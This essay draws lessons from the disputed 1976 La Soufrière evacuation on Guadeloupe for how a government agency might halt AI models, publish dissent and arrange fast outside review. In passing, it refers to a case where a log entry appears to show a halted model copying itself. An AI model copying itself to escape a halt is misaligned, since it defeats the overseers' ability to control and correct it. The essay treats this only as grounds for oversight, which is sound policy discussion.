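In 1976 French officials evacuated a large part of an island on disputed scientific advice. La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe in the Caribbean, had been producing more and more earthquakes for a year when it exploded on 8 July. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. The urgent question was whether fresh magma was rising. If so, the volcano might erupt as Montagne Pelée on nearby Martinique had in 1902, when it killed about 28,000 people. Otherwise, the explosions were only steam throwing out old rock.

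Haroun Tazieff, a famous volcanologist who ran the observatories of the Paris geophysics institute, inspected the volcano in July. He saw no sign of magma, reassured the prefect (the French government's representative) and left for Ecuador. Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, became much more worried. *Timeline of the volcanic crisis from July 1975* records that on 10 August a third scientist, John Tomblin, estimated a 25 per cent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance of a large eruption. Together these give a 12.5 per cent chance of a large eruption, which is enough to justify an evacuation if it would avert a loss more than eight times its cost.

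Two days later, scientists reported that the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, which would have meant magma was close to the surface. Tomblin, Brousse and the head of the local observatory then urged evacuation. On 15 August the prefect ordered 73,600 people to leave within a day. About 2,000 refused, and the rest left without injuries. The next day the prefect said there was only one chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen.

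Tazieff returned at the end of August and contradicted Brousse, and the scientists argued in the press. In September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion, and scientists later accepted that the glass report was an error. Tazieff's institute still removed him as head of its observatories in October. In mid-November an international committee led by the American geophysicist Frank Press met for four days, endorsed the August evacuation and said people could return.

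Evacuees were away for four to six months. The volcano exploded 26 times, the last in March 1977, but the big magmatic eruption never came and nobody died. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, put the cost at 60 per cent of a year's economic output per head. The capital, Basse-Terre, suffered further because the evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move its banana port elsewhere. Many islanders still believe that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

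The prefect's figure of one in 10,000 probably made this worse. If he had told people that the chance of disaster was perhaps one in eight, or even one in two, he would not have looked dishonest when the volcano stayed quiet.

Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues later assessed what the evidence had supported in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (2014). They built a network linking hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to observable signs, such as earthquakes and gas, and had experts estimate the probability of each link. For 31 August 1976, the network gave about a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 40 per cent chance of a magmatic one. The experts knew that no magmatic eruption had occurred, which if anything should have lowered the second figure. On these numbers, the evacuation was reasonable, and neither Tazieff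 nor Brousse had grounds for his confidence.

Volcanologists changed how they advise governments, partly because of this quarrel. Some began to give officials combined probabilities instead of conflicting judgments, as on Montserrat in the 1990s. In 1999 their international association published guidelines advising scientists to argue within the team but give the public one message. That is good advice if the message includes the range of opinion. Otherwise, the first scientist to disagree publicly will look like a whistleblower.

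### When a justified halt looks like a false alarm

The Independent's *Obituary* of Tazieff called the evacuation "needless" and said events had proved him right, but the lack of an eruption didn't prove that the evacuation was needless. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) described the crisis as a "still-born magmatic eruption", meaning that magma had begun to rise and then stopped. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did erupt in June 1991, soon after a similar evacuation, people praised the scientists for saving thousands of lives.

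An AI halt is harder to judge afterwards than an evacuation. Moving people away from a volcano doesn't stop it from erupting, so everyone eventually learns whether the warning was right. Halting a model removes the chance to see whether it would have caused harm. The agency should therefore keep a copy of the halted model, let an outside laboratory repeat the disputed test on isolated machines, and publish the result even if it is embarrassing.

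False alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings and casualties, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

Stating the odds can help the public accept a halt. In a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, students decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw a probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Reducing the number of false alarms helped less. An official who halts a model at a 5 per cent risk should say at the time that about 19 in 20 such halts will prove unnecessary.

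### Publishing the minority's reasons

Most of the evidence on published dissents comes from studies of courts. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott found in a 2009 experiment that people were more willing to accept a Supreme Court ruling when the justices were unanimous. Michael Salamone's later experiments had more mixed results. On prominent issues, a dissent could make the losing side more willing to accept the ruling, apparently because it showed that someone had argued their case.

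Dissents can also help people predict a panel's later decisions. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its interest-rate committee voted, and in 2004 Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that split votes helped to predict the next change in rates. Dissents on an AI panel might similarly be an early sign that a halt will soon end or need extending.

The WHO published both sides of its mpox committee's debate, so critics could argue with the committee's reasons instead of guessing at them. Nobody ran an experiment on whether publishing the debate made people accept the decision.

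### Staff dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Specialists inside an agency may disagree with its decision but have no vote on it. At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. A small panel reviews the opinion, and usually one of its members comes from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

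In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that both reactors should be shut down until the owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The reviewers disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. By then the Associated Press had reported on his confidential filing, so the public first heard of the dissent through a leak.

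The procedure has the advantages of leaving a record and obliging managers to answer. But 14 months is too long in an emergency, and some employees who have used the procedure say it hurt their careers. There seems to be no good evidence on whether it raises public trust. An AI agency could copy the procedure but set a deadline of a day or two and let the employee publish the dissent, with anything dangerous removed, as soon as the halt order goes out.

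### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that scientists on opposite sides of a public dispute should argue before a panel of neutral scientists and question each other's evidence. The panel would rule only on the facts, and elected officials would decide what to do. A federal task force he chaired worked out the details in 1976.

No government ever set up the court. In Minnesota, Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one in 1977 for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on terms. Many farmers who opposed the line cared about whether it should cross their land, which a court that ruled only on facts would not have considered.

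The closest real test was probably an FDA hearing on the sweetener aspartame. Three outside scientists heard both sides in early 1980 and, about eight months later, advised against approving aspartame until it had been tested further for brain tumours. The head of the FDA overruled them in July 1981. The hearing narrowed the dispute because the panel dismissed a separate claim about brain damage, but it did not end public suspicion of aspartame.

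A science court is far too slow to decide on a halt, but it would work better in the weeks after a provisional order. Cross-examination is good at exposing a claim that rests on a single observation nobody else has checked, such as the claim about the fresh glass.

### Outside review within days

The committee that ended the Guadeloupe quarrel needed only four days, but it met 38 days after the prefect asked for it. An AI agency could avoid most of that delay by clearing and contracting reviewers before any alarm.

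Reviewers could also start with the piece of evidence the decision depends on most. If a second laboratory had examined the August ash within days, the prefect would have known not to rely on the glass. He might have ordered the evacuation anyway because of the earthquakes, but Tazieff would have had less to attack. In the Friday-night case, reviewers could similarly ask two laboratories to examine the log entry that appears to show copying, without telling either one the other's answer.

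The evidence for quick reviews comes mostly from a few cases like this one. The Press committee's report helped officials reopen the area, but islanders' distrust lasted for decades, which suggests that a review may not restore trust even when it corrects a decision.

### Manufactured doubt

Publicising dissent gives interested parties a reason to produce more of it. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "Doubt is our product", and Ding and colleagues note that organised opponents of climate laws tried to convince the public that scientists disagreed. A developer facing a halt could lose billions and could easily afford to pay a few professors to dispute the need for it, and competitors could just as easily pay experts to raise alarm.

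Publicising dissenting experts can cancel the effect of telling people that experts agree, at least in an experiment. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in a 2017 study of 2,167 Americans. Telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a petition supposedly signed by over 31,000 dissenting scientists lowered it by about 9. People who saw both hardly changed their estimate. But a detailed warning about the petition, including that some signatures were fake, preserved almost two-thirds of the gain.

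The way officials present dissent also affects how well people can judge its size. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people who saw how many experts took each side of a question were worse at telling a lopsided split from an even one when they also read one comment from each side. An agency that publishes a 9–1 split should therefore avoid printing one essay for and one against at equal length. It could instead give the count first, then a short answer to each of the minority's arguments.

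Keeping dissent private, as some people recommend, would silence mainly the government's own specialists, who have read the logs and have no stake in the company. A developer's hired experts could still go on television. Secrecy did not prevent the security specialists' open letter in June 2026, and it left the government with no published findings to cite in reply.

Openness can reduce public support. In experiments reported in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Frank descriptions of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing. A halt depends less on public cooperation than a vaccine does, because the developer must obey whether or not the public approves. An AI agency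 can therefore better withstand a temporary loss of support, and it will need the public's trust when it orders the next halt.

Congress could limit the influence of paid dissent without hiding sincere dissent. The official record could count only specialists who were on the roster before the alarm and had read the logs, and it could list who had paid each of them in recent years. Anyone else could still criticise the order. The agency could warn on the first night that both the developer and its rivals may put forward their own experts, so that reporters would know to ask those experts what they had read and who was paying them.
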